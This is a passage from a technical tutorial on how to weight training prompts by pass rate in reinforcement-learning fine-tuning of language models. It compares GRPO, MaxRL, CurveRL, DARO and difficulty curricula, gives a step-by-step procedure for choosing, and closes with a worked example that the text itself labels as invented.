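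This example shows how much it can matter to compare rules at the same update length, as Zheng proposes. Two prompts have pass rates of 0.01 and 0.5, and each has its own copy of the one-parameter model. The table gives the log objective's first-order gain as a multiple of the gain from maximizing the average pass rate.

| Measure | Same learning rate | Same update length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pass@1 | 2.2 | 0.49 |
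| pass@8 | 17 | 3.9 |

At equal learning rates, the log objective seems more than twice as good as the other objective for pass@1, but when their steps are the same length, it is only half as good. It is still better for pass@8, though most of its apparent advantage there came from taking longer steps.

Equal weights (γ = 0) raise pass@1 fastest in a single small step. For any other measure, the best weight is the measure's derivative with respect to the pass rate. Noise is another reason to prefer a small γ, but looking at one step misses gains that build up over many steps, such as MaxRL's late lead in pass@1 on GSM8K.

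Zheng's work is theoretical and includes stylized curves but no training runs. Zheng suggests dividing the learning rate by the typical size of the advantages, which suits plain gradient descent. AdamW already cancels most of the effect of a constant change in gradient size, so people who use it should instead measure how far the parameters move per step and match that distance.

### Fitting the weights to the current pass rates

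A fixed weight treats a pass rate of 0.2 the same way whether most prompts are harder or most are easier. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CurveRL*, make the weight depend on where a prompt stands among recent ones. Let G(p) be the share of recent prompts with a pass rate of p or less, and g(p) the density of prompts at p. Their weight is

w(p) = g(p)/G(p).

CurveRL weights each prompt by the derivative of ln G(p), where G(p) is the rank of the prompt's pass rate p among recent pass rates. It therefore maximizes the logarithm of the prompt's rank instead of the logarithm of its pass rate. If recent pass rates are spread evenly, G(p) = p and the weight is 1/p, as in the log objective. CurveRL estimates G from the last ten batches and leaves out groups that are all correct or all wrong.

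CurveRL's weights can be quite different when pass rates bunch together. Suppose that, in groups of eight responses, the shares of prompts with one to seven correct responses are 30%, 10%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 35%. Relative to a prompt with one correct response, CurveRL gives a prompt with four a weight of 0.10 and a prompt with seven a weight of 0.35, while the log objective gives them 0.25 and 0.14. When many prompts are nearly solved, CurveRL therefore restores some of the extra weight that GRPO gives them.

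The objective also changes as the model trains. If G always matched the current pass rates exactly, the average of ln G(p) would stay at −1 however much the model improved, because G(p) depends only on how each pass rate ranks against the others. Sun and colleagues avoid this by holding G fixed within each update, but G still changes between updates, so the value of their objective can't measure progress over a whole run.

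They trained two Qwen3 base models on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with eight responses per prompt. These are averages over five benchmarks:

| Method | 1.7B, pass@1 | 1.7B, pass@64 | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 12.5% | 33.8% | 16.5% | 41.4% |
| GRPO | 16.1% | 32.6% | 25.1% | 43.7% |
| MaxRL | 16.9% | 37.7% | 26.4% | 48.7% |
| CurveRL | 17.1% | 39.9% | 26.7% | 53.4% |

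CurveRL's lead over MaxRL is negligible at pass@1 and 2.2 and 4.7 points at pass@64. The rules shared one training loop, so some of the difference may come from step size. On the smaller model, the window size matters about as much as the method. Using 1 or 50 batches instead of 10 lowered average pass@64 by about 2 points, on a slightly different set of benchmarks.

*DARO* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) learns a weight for each level of prompt difficulty during training, to keep any one level from dominating. Prompts with the same number of correct responses belong to the same level. The loss for a level is vL − ln v, where v is the level's weight and L is its ordinary GRPO loss. This is smallest at v = 1/L, so levels with a large loss get a small weight.

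The value of a policy-gradient loss is a poor measure of how much a prompt contributes to the update. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, so before the first update on a batch the loss is zero unless correct and wrong responses differ in length. Zhou and colleagues themselves derive a similar dependence on length. DARO's target weights therefore depend largely on how much longer wrong responses are than correct ones, and that gap has no clear connection to how useful a prompt is. The weights also may not get near their targets, because AdamW changes a parameter by roughly its learning rate per update. The learning rate here was 0.001, so about 600 updates could move a weight by only around 0.6.

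DAPO is the fairest baseline for DARO, since both methods generate extra groups and discard those whose answers are all correct or all wrong. Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, DARO scored 50.8% against DAPO's 48.4% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 40.6% against 40.1% on a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and 21.4% against 20.3% on Llama-3.1-8B. Plain GRPO scored 49.4% on the larger Qwen model, so part of DARO's lead there reflects a poor result for DAPO.

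### Evidence from difficulty curricula

A curriculum changes which prompts the model trains on over time. Li, Chen and Lu (*A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, using only prompts whose current measured pass rate fell inside a band. In the staged version, they lowered the band from 0.625–0.875 to 0.125–0.375 in five steps, moving to the next band when accuracy on a separate set of problems stopped improving. Each result below is a mean over three runs.

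| Training | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| GRPO on all prompts | 64.4% |
| Band fixed at 0.375–0.625 | 64.5% |
| Easy-to-hard order fixed before training | 65.2% |
| Staged, best checkpoint in the 0.25–0.5 band | 65.9% |
| Staged, after 100 more updates in the 0.125–0.375 band | 64.1% |

Moving to moderately harder prompts helped in all three runs, but making them harder still erased the gain. The comparison slightly disadvantages the staged curriculum, because Li and colleagues picked the best test score from each baseline run but chose the staged checkpoint without looking at the test set. Still, the staged curriculum beat the fixed order by only about nine of 1,319 questions, and the fixed order is much simpler to run.

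In the run described in detail, training on the hardest band also made the model worse at hard problems. Its accuracy on held-out problems from that band fell from 52% to 45%, so it wasn't simply getting better at hard problems at the expense of easy ones. The cause might be noise from groups with only one to three correct responses, or training for too long.

Difficulty labels went out of date quickly. Li and colleagues followed 1,495 problems through a GRPO run. Of those that started with pass rates between 0.375 and 0.625, only 21% were still in that range at the end. Some of this movement is sampling error, since each estimate used 32 responses. The difficulty ranking changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between start and finish, which may be why the fixed order still worked.

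FADE starts with hard prompts and shifts toward easier ones, while this curriculum does the opposite. Yet results were best in both sets of experiments when the emphasis was on pass rates between about 0.25 and 0.5. That range is a reasonable starting point for a model that already solves a fair share of its prompts, though the evidence comes only from programming problems and grade-school mathematics.

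### A procedure for choosing

1. **Fix the measure that matters in use.** If users get one answer, the measure is pass@1 and the natural weight is 1. If a system makes k attempts and can check them, the measure is pass@k. With many attempts and no verifier, the usual method is a majority vote, which succeeds when the correct answer is more common than any wrong one, so the most valuable gains are on prompts close to that threshold.
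2. **Plot the pass rates.** Sample at least 32 responses, and preferably 64, to a few hundred or more training prompts. Read some of the accepted responses to the hardest prompts, where false successes make up the largest share.
3. **Choose a weight and a group size together.** Multiply the number of prompts at each pass rate by the effective gradient weight for the planned group size. This shows where the training effort will go, assuming that S₁ − S₀ has a similar length across prompts. If pass@k matters but pass@1 must not fall, a mild preference for hard prompts, such as 1/√p or MaxRL, is safer than the pass@k weight.
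4. **Tune the learning rate for each objective.** Try at least three values per rule, record how far the parameters move per step, and compare the rules at their best settings. Include RLOO as a baseline, and repeat the final comparison with different random seeds.
5. **Track several measures on held-out prompts.** These should include pass@1, pass@k, the share of prompts solved at least once, and the cosine between the gradient of average pass@1 and the gradient of the training objective. Compute the two gradients from different responses, because shared noise would make them look more alike than they are.
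6. **Write down the stopping signs before the run.** Stop or change the weight if pass@1 drops by more than an agreed amount, if the cosine is negative at two checks in a row, or if the share of prompts solved at least once falls when many attempts matter. Stop as well if training reward rises while a stricter verifier finds no improvement.

The cosine gives early warning of interference between prompts. It needs repeated checks, because the conflict can develop during training.

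### A worked example with invented data

This example is invented, including the training results. A developer has 10,000 programming problems with reliable tests. The finished product will make up to eight attempts at a problem and return the first that passes the user's tests, so the main measure is pass@8. Users also dislike waiting, so the developer will let pass@1 fall no more than one point below its best value.

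The next table shows the pass rates, along with each group's share of the total effective gradient weight for 16 responses per prompt.

| Pass rate | Problems | Groups with mixed results | RLOO | GRPO | MaxRL | pass@8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 2,000 | 15% | 2% | 4% | 10% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 81% | 21% | 26% | 50% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | almost 100% | 60% | 49% | 35% | 4% |
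| 0.9 | 1,500 | 81% | 16% | 20% | 5% | almost 0% |
| 0.99 | 500 | 15% | 1% | 1% | 0.2% | almost 0% |

The starting model has a pass@1 of 30.7% and a pass@8 of 52.9%. Training directly for pass@8 would put 96% of the weight on problems with pass rates of 0.1 or less, and nothing would keep the model from getting worse at the 2,000 problems it already solves reliably. MaxRL also favors the hard problems but puts 40% of the weight on the rest. The developer chooses MaxRL, with RLOO as the baseline.

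About 48% of groups will give no update. Discarding the roughly 3,050 problems that had no success in screening would reduce that share, but about a third of them are solvable. The developer screened each problem with only 64 responses, and a problem with a pass rate of 0.01 fails all 64 more than half the time. The developer therefore keeps all of these problems but samples each one a quarter as often until one of its responses succeeds, accepting that this also cuts its weight to a quarter.

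At a pass rate of 0.01, doubling the group size to 32 would raise the share of useful groups from 15% to 28%. But with the same number of responses per step, it would also halve the number of problems in each batch, so the developer stays with 16.

Before that change in sampling, the root-mean-square advantage is about five times as large under MaxRL as under RLOO. With plain gradient descent, a fifth of RLOO's learning rate would be a sensible first guess for MaxRL. The developer uses AdamW, so she starts both rules with the same three learning rates and logs parameter movement to check whether one takes longer steps. In short trial runs, each at its best learning rate, MaxRL scores 2 points higher than RLOO on pass@8 and half a point lower on pass@1.

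The main run uses MaxRL. Every 200 steps, the developer samples 64 responses to each of 500 held-out problems. Sampling error is then about 0.2 points for pass@1 and 0.3 for pass@8. Selected checks look like this:

| Step | pass@1 | pass@8 | Solved at least once in 64 | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30.7% | 52.9% | 69.5% | +0.30 |
| 400 | 38.1% | 60.4% | 73.8% | +0.15 |
| 800 | 41.0% | 63.2% | 75.0% | +0.04 |
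| 1,000 | 40.6% | 63.9% | 75.2% | −0.12 |
| 1,200 | 39.7% | 64.0% | 75.1% | −0.18 |

At step 1,200, pass@1 is 1.3 points below its best and the cosine has been negative twice in a row, so two of the stopping signs have appeared. Pass@8 has gained only 0.8 points since step 800. The developer returns to the step 800 checkpoint and trains for another 200 steps with RLOO, much as Walder and Karkhanis switched from pass@8 to pass@1 late in training. Pass@1 rises to 42.6%, while pass@8 stays about the same at 63.0%. The developer releases this version because it solves about as many problems within eight attempts and succeeds more often on the first.
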